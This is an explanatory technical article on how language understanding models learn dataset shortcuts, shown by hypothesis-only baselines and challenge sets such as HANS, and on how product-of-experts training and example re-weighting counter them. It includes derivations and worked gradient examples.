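# Product of experts and example re-weighting for debiasing language understanding models, and their limits with little training data

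## What shortcuts do language understanding models learn, and how are they exposed?

Natural language understanding covers tasks whose answers depend on what a text means, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers usually train models for these tasks on large sets of labelled examples. These datasets contain artifacts, which are patterns left by the way people made the data that predict the label without the skill the task should test. A model can learn to use an artifact as a shortcut, for example by answering *contradiction* whenever the second sentence contains *not*. Product of experts and example re-weighting are two families of training methods that try to prevent this. Both use a deliberately limited model that relies on the shortcut (the biased model) to guide the training of the model that people will actually use (the main model). Both came into use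 for language tasks around 2019, when the standard model for such work was BERT, released by Google in 2018. Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from models of about BERT's size.

### The tasks and their training sets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides how they relate. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is *entailment*. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so its label is *neutral*. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so its label is *contradiction*.

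Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave those sentences to crowd workers as a model answer. They showed about 2,500 workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked for one new sentence per label. The resulting Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 pairs, 550,152 of them for training. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, repeated the procedure with premises from ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. Their corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The training data and the "matched" test set come from the same five genres, and the "mismatched" test set comes from the other five.

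In fact verification, a model judges whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient to decide. The usual training set is FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote its 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia, and about 145,000 of them form the training split. In paraphrase detection, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard dataset is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), which consists of questions from the website Quora. The version in the *GLUE* benchmark (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) has 364,000 training pairs.

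### Fine-tuning and the cross-entropy loss

Most of this work follows the recipe described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). A network first learns from a very large amount of unlabelled text. Researchers then add one output layer and continue training on labelled examples of a particular task, a stage called fine-tuning.

For each input the output layer produces one score $z_k$ per label, and the softmax function turns the $K$ scores into probabilities that add up to one:

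$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over all $N$ training examples, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label $y_i$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,y_i}$$

Suppose the scores for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 2, 0 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The loss is 0.24 if entailment is correct and 2.24 if contradiction is correct. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for label $k$ is $p_k - 1$ if that label is correct and $p_k$ otherwise, where $p_k$ is the label's probability. An example the model confidently gets right therefore hardly changes the weights, while a confident mistake changes them a lot. The loss depends on the probabilities and not on how the model arrived at them, so a shortcut that gives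 the right label lowers the loss as much as understanding the sentences would.

### The habits of crowd workers

Writing three hypotheses for every premise is repetitive, so people settle into routines. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker dropped the detail and wrote that at least three people were there. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive, that she sells the sticks to provide for her family. The contradiction uses "not" to say that she is not taking money.

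Across the corpus, words like "nobody", "no" and "never" go with contradiction, generic nouns like "animal" and "instrument" with entailment, and purpose clauses with neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the instructions primed some of this, since the dog example contains both "animals outdoors" and a purpose clause. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses were in contradictions, as were 88% of the occurrences of "sleeping". "Sleeping" is so common in contradictions because the premises are photo captions, most of which describe somebody doing something, and the quickest way to contradict that is to say the person is asleep.

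High word overlap between premise and hypothesis correlates with entailment, because deleting words from a premise is an easy way to write something that follows from it. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory hypotheses.

FEVER also has a negation shortcut. Thorne and colleagues noticed during trials that most annotators struggled to negate a claim in any way other than adding "not", so they changed the interface to highlight the word and discourage its use. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, still found that 83% of the training claims containing "did not" are labeled *refuted*, compared with about a fifth of all training claims. In QQP, the shortcut comes from how the pairs were selected. Its non-paraphrases are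 mostly related questions in different words, so pairs that share nearly all their words tend to be paraphrases.

### Hypothesis-only baselines

A simple way to measure how much such habits reveal about the label is to train a classifier on the hypothesis alone, which is called a hypothesis-only baseline. NLI labels describe the relation between two sentences, and the workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every premise, so a classifier that never sees the premise should do little better than always guessing the most frequent label, which is right about 34% of the time on SNLI.

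Poliak and colleagues trained a model on only the hypotheses of each of ten NLI datasets. It reached 69.0% on SNLI, the score expected from someone who knows the answer to a little over half of the pairs and guesses on the rest. On MNLI it reached about 55%, compared with 35% for always choosing the most frequent label. Gururangan and colleagues got similar scores (67.0% and 53.9%) with a much simpler classifier based on counts of words and word pairs. On FEVER, Schuster and colleagues' BERT scored 61.7% from the claim without the evidence, where chance is 33.3%. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored a similar 61.5% from claims alone, compared with 88.9% when it also had the evidence.

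A high score from a model that sees only the hypothesis or claim is strong evidence of artifacts, but part of it can come from legitimate knowledge. One of Poliak and colleagues' datasets contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", which anyone can label correctly without a premise. To check how much such knowledge mattered in FEVER, Schuster and colleagues trained two claim-only classifiers. The one with pretrained word vectors, which carry some knowledge of the world, scored 57.3%, and the one with random vectors scored 54.1%, so most of the advantage over chance had to come from patterns in the claims. Not every dataset has the problem, since on four of Poliak and colleagues' ten, the hypothesis-only baseline did no better than always choosing the most frequent label. Its largest relative gains over that label came on SNLI and MNLI, where people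 had been asked to write the hypotheses.

Newer ways of collecting data have had mixed results. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a dataset whose annotators tried to write examples that current models would get wrong. Hypothesis-only models score only about 42% on the second and third rounds of collection, but the full RoBERTa model scored only 43%, so the low baseline is weak evidence that a model that could do the task would need the premise. Having a language model write the hypotheses does not remove the artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a hypothesis-only BERT classifier trained on human-written SNLI data scored 72% on SNLI's own test pairs and 88% on pairs written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain much the same give-away patterns as the crowd workers', in a stronger form.

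### HANS

Hypothesis-only baselines cannot detect shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as word overlap. They can show that a dataset allows a shortcut, but not whether a full model uses it. To test that, researchers build challenge sets, which are test sets where a known shortcut fails.

The best known is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. It targets three rules that a model might apply in place of inference:

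- Lexical overlap: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule wrongly gives entailment for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken stretch of its own words. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- Constituent: a premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

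To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounded absurd. When an example depended on which constructions a verb allows, they used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in each relevant construction in MNLI. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so a model's *neutral* and *contradiction* answers both count as non-entailment.

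After standard fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on the MNLI test set. On the half of HANS where the answer is entailment, it scored between 95% and 99%. On the other half, where chance is 50%, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. It misclassified every pair that only swaps subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Three older architectures mostly did even worse. Crowd workers also found HANS fairly difficult, scoring 76% overall, while linguists scored 97%. But the crowd workers did about as well on non-entailments (77%) as on entailments (75%), so difficulty alone does not explain why BERT's errors were concentrated on non-entailments.

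The MNLI training data largely explain this behaviour. McCoy and colleagues counted the training pairs in which every hypothesis word occurs in the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in the other 261, which are counterexamples because the shortcut gives them the wrong label. A model that used only the overlap would minimise its cross-entropy on these pairs by giving entailment a probability of about 0.89. For subsequences there were 1,274 supporting pairs and 72 counterexamples, and for constituents 1,004 and 58. Even these counts overstate the evidence against the shortcut, because 133 of the 261 counterexamples have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can fit them by learning a second shortcut about negation.

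McCoy and colleagues concluded that the poor results on HANS came more from the training data than from the network. Other work had shown that BERT learns syntactic distinctions such as that between subject and object, and BERT did very well on HANS once they added HANS-like examples to its training data.

### Hard subsets, FEVER-Symmetric and PAWS

Other challenge sets start from existing data. Gururangan and colleagues put every test example that their hypothesis-only classifier got right into an "easy" subset and the rest into a "hard" one. The best of the three models they tried, all older than BERT, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI's matched test set, the two scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. The hard subsets still contain artifacts, because removing the contradictions that contain "no" makes the word a clue to the other two labels.

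Schuster and colleagues built FEVER-Symmetric, a set of only 956 pairs in which a model that sees just the claim can do no better than chance. For example, one original pair has a claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence of evidence that agrees. They wrote a second pair in which both the claim and the evidence call him American, then also paired each claim with the other's evidence. Each claim therefore appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2% on ordinary FEVER development data to 58.3% on the newly generated pairs. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, measured nearly the same drop, from 86.0% to 56.5%.

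*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests paraphrase models on sentence pairs made by a program that swaps words within a sentence while keeping it fluent. Five people judged each pair. "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" share every word but are not paraphrases. BERT fine-tuned on Quora Question Pairs (QQP) scores over 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would score almost as well as BERT did.

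### Why in-distribution accuracy hides the problem

In-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on test data made the same way as the training data, was high for all of these models. He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, explain why in terms of distribution shift. Let $P$ be the distribution behind the training data and $Q$ the one a model meets in use, and let $b(x)$ stand for those features of an input $x$ that predict the label only because of how people made the data. These features may be just as common under $Q$ as under $P$, but their relation to the label changes:

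$$p(y \mid b(x)) \neq q(y \mid b(x))$$

In everyday writing, the word "not" is a much weaker sign that two sentences conflict than it is in a dataset whose writers were paid to contradict captions. An ordinary test set is a random sample from $P$, so the shortcut works as well there as it did in training.

A model can rely on a shortcut and lose little accuracy on MNLI. The 261 counterexamples to the lexical overlap rule make up about 7 in every 10,000 training pairs. If such counterexamples are equally rare in the test data, a model that gets them all wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

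Testing on new subject matter also does little to expose shortcuts. The premises in MNLI's mismatched test set come from genres absent from the training data, but workers wrote the hypotheses using the same procedure as for the training data. Gururangan and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 52.3% on this set, almost as high as on the matched set.

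## How does a product of experts steer a model away from a shortcut?

Ordinary training favours a shortcut because using it lowers the loss on most examples. Product-of-experts training removes most of that advantage by computing the loss on the combined prediction of the main model and a biased model that already uses the shortcut. The biased model has lowered the loss about as far as the shortcut can, so the main model can lower it further mainly by using the rest of the input.

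### Multiplying probabilities

The name "product of experts" comes from *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002), which builds complicated probability distributions out of simple ones. The usual way to combine models is a mixture, which takes a weighted average of their probabilities, and an average cannot be sharper than the models it combines. Hinton instead multiplied the probabilities and rescaled the results to add up to one. He called the models experts because each can specialise in one constraint. In a model of English sentences, one expert could check that the tenses agree, another that subject and verb agree in number, and a third that adjectives of size and colour come in the usual order. The product gives a low probability to a sentence that badly violates any of these constraints, however well it satisfies the others.

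Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Averaging these gives 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075. Multiplying them gives 0.54, 0.015 and 0.005, which add up to 0.56, and dividing by that sum gives about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. Both models favour the same label, so the product is more confident than either model.

Hinton's models were hard to train because the rescaling required a sum over every possible data point, and much of his paper is about avoiding that sum. A classifier does not have this difficulty because its sum has only one term per label. Unlike Hinton's method, debiasing uses the product only during training and then discards one of the experts.

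### The training recipe

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He and colleagues, working at the same time, applied the product to dataset artifacts. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Train a biased model on the training set with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, but restrict it to the shortcut. If the artifacts are in the hypotheses, for example, show it only the hypotheses.
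2. Freeze the biased model, so that its weights no longer change, and compute its label probabilities $b$ for every training example.
3. Train the main model on the full inputs. For each example, multiply its probabilities $p$ by $b$, rescale, compute the cross-entropy loss on the result $\hat{p}$, and update only the main model.
4. Discard the biased model and use $p$ alone to make predictions.

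In symbols, the combined prediction, also called the ensemble's prediction, is

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \hat{p}_k = \frac{p_k\, b_k}{\sum_j p_j\, b_j}$$

If a hypothesis contains "not", the biased model might give contradiction a probability of 0.9. If the label is contradiction, the combined prediction is right before the main model has learned anything, so the loss is already low. If the label is entailment, the combined prediction is badly wrong. Because "not" points to the wrong label, the main model can correct the prediction only by finding something else in the premise and hypothesis that outweighs the biased model's prediction.

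Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues train the main and biased models at the same time, which saves a separate training run. The two may share components, such as the sentence encoder, so they stop the biased model's own loss from changing any shared weights. Otherwise, the shared encoder would learn to represent the shortcut. For datasets with several known artifacts, they train one biased model for each and multiply all of their predictions with the main model's. They chose this over a single biased classifier that sees all the shortcut features because that classifier could also learn relations between the features.

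The method also works outside sentence classification. Developers train chatbots with reward models, which score answers as human raters would and tend to give longer answers higher scores. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a main reward model with 7 billion parameters together with a biased one with 560 million. They added random noise to the small model's input to disrupt the text's meaning and leave little besides length to base a score on. After training, they used only the large model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also uses a separate model to capture the length bias, but replaces the product with a penalty on the correlation between the two models' scores.

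Some authors use "product of experts" more loosely, to include example re-weighting. For example, the method in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) multiplies each example's loss by a weight and never multiplies the two models' probabilities.

### The argument from Bayes' rule

Clark and colleagues justify the product with a short derivation. Let $y$ be the label, $s$ the shortcut features of an example (such as whether the hypothesis contains "not") and $r$ everything else in it. The derivation assumes that $s$ and $r$ are independent given the label. For "not", this means that among contradictions, the pairs with "not" in the hypothesis are otherwise no different from the pairs without it, and likewise for the other labels. Then

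$$\Pr(y \mid s, r) \;\propto\; \Pr(y \mid r)\,\Pr(s \mid y, r) \;=\; \Pr(y \mid r)\,\Pr(s \mid y) \;\propto\; \Pr(y \mid r)\,\frac{\Pr(y \mid s)}{\Pr(y)}$$

The first step applies Bayes' rule, the second uses the assumption, and the third applies Bayes' rule again, dropping the factor $\Pr(s)$ because it is the same for every label.

Training pushes the ensemble towards the left-hand side, the best prediction from all the features. The biased model already supplies $\Pr(y \mid s)$, so if the labels are equally common, the main model only needs to supply $\Pr(y \mid r)$, the prediction from everything except the shortcut. Researchers would like to train a model of $\Pr(y \mid r)$ directly, but they usually cannot remove the shortcut features from the text and leave the rest intact.

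Suppose there are two equally common labels, contradiction and no contradiction. In one sentence pair, the word "not" favours contradiction by 9 to 1 in the training data, and the rest of the text favours it by 4 to 1. If the two are independent given the label, the odds multiply to 36 to 1, a probability of about 0.97. Ordinary training teaches a model to give 36 to 1. In a product of experts, the biased model contributes the 9 to 1, so the main model fits the data best by giving 4 to 1, which is also correct for text where "not" is no sign of contradiction.

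Clark and colleagues leave out the factor $\Pr(y)$. For MNLI, they do so because its three labels are equally common. When some labels are more common than others, as in FEVER, leaving it out shifts the main model towards the rarer labels. The later paper *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) includes the factor explicitly.

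The main model's best prediction is the best overall prediction divided by the biased model's, so errors in the biased model carry over to the main model. Suppose the biased model in the example were overconfident and gave odds of 99 to 1 for contradiction when it saw "not", where the data justify only 9 to 1. The main model would then fit the data best with odds of 36 to 99, and so predict no contradiction, although both sources of evidence favour contradiction. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods*, proved that, with two labels, this reversal happens exactly when the biased model gives the most likely label a higher probability than all the features together justify. In the example, these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97.

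They also found that the probabilities from typical biased models clearly differ from the true label frequencies on both MNLI and FEVER. Correcting these probabilities before training the main model improved accuracy on the challenge sets. One of their two corrections, temperature scaling, only divides the biased model's scores by one learned number before the softmax.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, derive nearly the same formula without assuming independence. They aim to maximise the average accuracy over all combinations of a label and a shortcut feature, so that a rare combination counts as much as a common one. Their loss adds to each label's score the logarithm of how often that label occurs in training together with the example's shortcut feature. This amounts to multiplying by the output of an accurate biased model that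 sees only that feature. They prove that minimising this loss maximises this average accuracy, as long as each example has exactly one value of the shortcut feature.

In MNLI, 2,158 pairs support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 are counterexamples. If entailment and non-entailment are the only labels, the correction based on these counts raises the score for entailment by $\log(2158/261)$, or about 2.1, relative to the score for non-entailment. On a counterexample, the main model must therefore score non-entailment about 2.1 points above entailment to bring the combined prediction to 50%.

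### Fitting the residual

He et al. derived the same loss from residual fitting, an old method in statistics. It fits a simple model to the data, then fits a second model to the residual, the part that the simple model gets wrong. Their method, DRiFt ("Debias by Residual Fitting"), trains a biased classifier, freezes it, and trains a second classifier so that the sum of the two models' pre-softmax scores predicts the label. Adding these scores is the same as multiplying the models' probabilities and rescaling, so DRiFt is a product of experts.

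They also rewrote the loss in a form that separates ordinary training from the correction. For an example with correct label $y$,

$$-\log \hat{p}_y = -\log p_y + \log \sum_k p_k\, b_k - \log b_y$$

The first term is the main model's ordinary cross-entropy loss. The last does not depend on the main model, so it has no effect on training. The middle term is large when the two models put their probability on the same labels, so it penalises the main model for agreeing with the biased one. When the biased model gives the correct label a probability close to one, the gradient of this penalty nearly cancels the gradient of the ordinary loss, and the main model learns almost nothing from the example.

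To test the method, He and colleagues added an artificial shortcut to SNLI. Every hypothesis began with the name of a label, which was usually the correct one in the training data and random in the test data. When the prefix revealed the label of 90% of the training examples, ordinarily trained models lost about 20 points of accuracy compared with training without the prefix. Models trained with DRiFt and a hypothesis-only biased model lost at most about 5 points. When the prefix was correct on every training example, both kinds of model did no better than chance on the test data, because no training example contradicted the shortcut.

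### The gradient on a single example

The product leaves the formula for the gradient unchanged and only replaces the probabilities in it. The biased model's log-probabilities are constants added to the main model's scores $z$, so the derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat{p}_k - 1 \;\text{ if } k \text{ is the correct label}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \hat{p}_k \;\text{ otherwise}$$

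Training therefore pushes the correct label's score up with a strength of $1 - \hat{p}_y$, instead of the $1 - p_y$ used in ordinary training. The table shows the effect on a main model that gives three labels the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, when the first label is correct.

| Biased model | Its probabilities | Ensemble's probabilities | Push on the correct label's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.40 |
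| Certain and right | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Certain and wrong | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.89, 0.02 | 0.90 |

When the biased model is uncertain, the push on the correct label's score is 0.40, the same as in ordinary training. It falls to about one eleventh of that when the biased model is certain and right, and more than doubles when the biased model is certain and wrong. A counterexample therefore has about 25 times as much influence on the correct label's score as an example that the shortcut solves, even though the main model's own prediction is the same in both cases. The direction of the update also changes, because nearly all of the downward push on the counterexample falls on the second label, which the shortcut favours.

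The push on a counterexample continues even after the main model has learned to answer it correctly. If the main model reaches 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 on the example in the last row, ordinary training would push with a strength of only 0.1. The ensemble still gives the correct label only 0.38, so it pushes with a strength of 0.62. On examples that the shortcut solves, the push is weaker than in ordinary training. A main model that has learned nothing and gives each label one third would get a push of 0.67 in ordinary training, but gets only 0.1 when the biased model already gives the correct label 0.9. Clark and colleagues point out that this effectively shrinks the training set, because training puts little pressure on the main model to solve the examples on which the biased model does well.

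### Three regimes

Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, group training examples by the same three conditions as in the table. Their biased model was a very small BERT with about 4 million parameters, and the main model had 110 million. They work out the case of two labels, where each model needs only one score, $m$ for the main model and $w$ for the biased one. A positive score favours the correct label. The push on $m$ is then

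$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m+w)}}$$

This is the curve for ordinary training, shifted sideways by $w$.

When the biased model is uncertain, $w$ is zero and the main model learns as in ordinary training. If the biased model is confident and right, with $w = 5$, say, the push is below 0.01 even at $m = 0$, where the main model is still uncertain. In ordinary training, the push becomes that small only once the main model is equally confident in the correct label. If the biased model is confident and wrong, with $w = -5$, the push is still 0.5 at $m = 5$, where the main model already gives the correct label a probability above 0.99.

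The main model learns not to follow the shortcut from the examples that the biased model gets wrong with high certainty, so the method depends on the training set having some. Sanh and colleagues checked this for MNLI and found many examples in all three regimes.

### Mixing in the ordinary loss

Training on the product alone usually costs some in-distribution accuracy. The main model sees very little gradient from the typical examples, and nothing requires it to be accurate without the biased model's help. Sanh and colleagues therefore add back a smaller amount of ordinary cross-entropy:

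$$L = -\log \hat{p}_y - 0.3 \log p_y$$

In the worked example, this raises the push from 0.04 to 0.16 when the biased model is certain and right, and from 0.90 to 1.02 when it is certain and wrong. The counterexample now has about 6.5 times the influence of the typical example, down from 25 times. On MNLI, the mixed loss recovered most of the lost accuracy, scoring 83.3% compared with 81.4% for the product alone and 84.5% for ordinary training. However, it gave up part of the improvement on HANS.

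The trade-off was different in question answering. On SQuAD, where a model must find the answer to a question in a given passage, the mixed loss did better than the pure product on both the ordinary test and a challenge set that adds misleading sentences to the passages. Sanh and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned some useful things about the task, and that the pure product forced the main model to avoid them.

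Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, reach a similar compromise by weakening the biased model as training goes on. At each step they raise its probabilities to a power $\alpha$, which starts at 1 and falls steadily, and rescale them. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16. If $\alpha$ reached zero, they would be equal and the loss would be ordinary cross-entropy. This method, which they call annealing, raised accuracy on MNLI from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered it on HANS by 1.7 points. They warn that if $\alpha$ ends too low, the main model can pick up the shortcut late in training.

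### Over-correction

The derivation from Bayes' rule fails when the rest of the text indicates whether the shortcut works. Suppose "not" strongly predicts contradiction in most of a training set but doesn't predict any label in pairs from telephone conversations. A biased model that only checks for "not" gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 in both cases. The main model reads the whole text, so it can recognise a telephone conversation. If nothing else in a telephone pair points to any label, the best combined prediction is one third for each. To produce it, the main model has to cancel the biased model's prediction by giving about 0.49 to entailment, 0.49 to neutral and 0.03 to contradiction.

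During training the two errors cancel and the ensemble predicts correctly. After training, the biased model is removed, and the main model tends to rule out contradiction whenever a telephone conversation contains "not", which is the opposite of the original shortcut. Clark and colleagues produced this effect with an artificial shortcut. Their main model gave the label indicated by the shortcut an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased model would give it 33%. The proof by Liu and colleagues does not rule out this effect, because balancing the labels within each value of the shortcut feature leaves the other patterns in the training data in place, including the one that marks where the shortcut fails.

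A related failure occurs when the biased model has learned part of the real task, because the product then discourages the main model from using that knowledge too. In a 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues applied the 2019 method using ordinary classifiers, smaller than the main model, as the biased models. The main models always did poorly, sometimes hardly better than chance. The researchers think the small classifiers, trained on their own, had learned far more than the shortcut, so the main model was pushed away from valid ways of solving the task.

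### The learned mixin

To prevent over-correction, Clark and colleagues proposed in 2019 to let the main model decide, for each example, how much the biased model should count. They call this the learned mixin:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,v \cdot h(x)}\big)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which it computes its scores, and $v$ is a list of weights learned with the rest of the model. The formula for $g$ keeps it above zero, so the model cannot reverse the biased model's prediction. When $g = 1$, the learned mixin is the plain product, and when $g$ is close to zero, it is almost ordinary training. In the telephone example, the main model could set $g$ close to zero whenever it recognised a conversation, and would then have no biased prediction to cancel. In the artificial test, it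 learned to switch the biased model off where the shortcut was unreliable, and the over-correction disappeared.

The same freedom also gives the main model a way around debiasing. If it sets $g$ close to zero on every example, it can learn the shortcut itself and reach the same training loss. Clark and colleagues saw this happen. On the version of SQuAD with misleading sentences, the average value of $g$ was 0.13, and the learned mixin scored no better than ordinary training. They therefore added a penalty to the loss:

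$$R = \lambda\, H\big(\mathrm{softmax}(g(x) \log b)\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is highest when all labels have the same probability and zero when one label has all of it, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the biased model gives three labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 1.10 at $g = 0$, 0.39 at $g = 1$ and 0.04 at $g = 2$. The penalty therefore discourages setting $g$ to 0, which would switch the biased model off. With the penalty, the average $g$ on SQuAD rose to 5.16, and the score on the challenge set rose from 42.3 to 51.8. The plain product scored 47.2.

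The learned mixin helped most on a test of questions about pictures, in which the usual answer to each type of question differs between the training and test data. Ordinary training scored 39.2%, the plain product 39.9%, the learned mixin 48.7%, and the learned mixin with the penalty 52.1%. But the plain product did better than both versions of the mixin on HANS when the main model was BERT.

The results with the penalty probably overstate what a user could expect. Clark and colleagues had no separate data on which the shortcut failed, so they chose $\lambda$ using the test sets, a problem they acknowledge. The best value ranged from 0.005 to 2 across their experiments, so a value that works for one dataset cannot be relied on for another. Xiong and colleagues add that the learned mixin loses the product's theoretical guarantee. Because $g$ can take any positive value, the main model's best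 solution may not be the prediction without the shortcut, even when the biased model is perfect.

In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues try to make the independence assumption true instead of working around its failure. They train a small model and a large one together, fit the final layer of each to predict the label as well as it can on its own, and then multiply the two predictions. If both models use the same clue, the product counts it twice, so odds of 9 to 1 become 81 to 1. This makes the ensemble overconfident and raises its loss, so training tends to remove the clue from one of the models. A small extra loss on the small model's own predictions makes that model more likely to be the one that keeps the simple clues.

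## How does example re-weighting work, and how does it differ from a product of experts?

Example re-weighting uses the same frozen biased model as a product of experts but doesn't combine the two models' predictions. It computes the main model's ordinary cross-entropy loss on each example, then multiplies that loss by a weight based on how well the biased model did on the example.

### The basic weight

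Clark and colleagues included re-weighting in their 2019 experiments as a baseline for their own methods. Their weight is one minus the probability that the biased model gives to the correct label:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - b_{i,y_i}) \log p_{i,y_i}$$

The example's loss shrinks to a tenth of its original size if the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, but only to 95% if that probability is 0.05. The weight multiplies the whole gradient, so the gradient for the correct label's score has magnitude $(1 - b_y)(1 - p_y)$, where $b_y$ and $p_y$ are the probabilities that the biased and main models give the correct label. The table uses the earlier example of a main model that gives three labels the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first label is correct.

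| Biased model | Its probability for the correct label | Push in ordinary training | Push with re-weighting | Push with a product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Certain and right | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certain and wrong | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

The two methods work almost identically on the example that the shortcut solves. On the counterexample, re-weighting updates the model slightly less than ordinary training does, while a product of experts updates it more than twice as much.

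Part of this gap is a matter of scale, because training code can divide all the weights by their average. Suppose nine examples in ten have a weight of 0.1 and the tenth, a counterexample, has a weight of 0.95. The average is 0.185, so dividing by it gives the counterexample a weight of about 5.1 and a push of about 2.1, and gives each typical example a push of about 0.22. The counterexample's push is still 9.5 times that of a typical example, compared with about 25 times for the product of experts.

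Re-weighting changes only the size of an example's update, whereas a product of experts can also change its direction. On the counterexample, re-weighting therefore lowers the scores of the two wrong labels in the same proportion as ordinary training would. Unlike the product's updates, its updates also shrink once the main model classifies the counterexample correctly.

### Which prediction the weights favour

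Re-weighting gives different weights to examples that share an input but have different labels, which changes the label frequencies that the main model fits. If the true probability of label $k$ is $\Pr(k \mid x)$ and examples with that label have weight $w_k$, the prediction with the lowest loss is proportional to $\Pr(k \mid x)\,w_k$. For a product of experts, it is proportional to $\Pr(k \mid x)/b_k$, where $b_k$ is the bias model's probability for label $k$. A weight of $1/b_k$ would therefore give the same solution as the product of experts.

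With two labels, the basic weight also removes the shortcut's effect, because $(1-b_1)/(1-b_2)$ equals $b_2/b_1$. In the earlier two-label example, "not" and the rest of the text together favoured contradiction by 36 to 1. Weighting contradiction by 0.1 and the other label by 0.9 reduces this to 4 to 1, the odds from the rest of the text alone.

With three labels, the basic weight is too weak to cancel the bias. If the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each, the basic weight makes a counterexample count 9.5 times as much as a typical example, while the inverse weight makes it count 18 times as much. When "not" is the only clue in a sentence pair, a main model trained with the product learns to give each label a probability of one third, while one trained with the basic weight learns to give contradiction 0.49.

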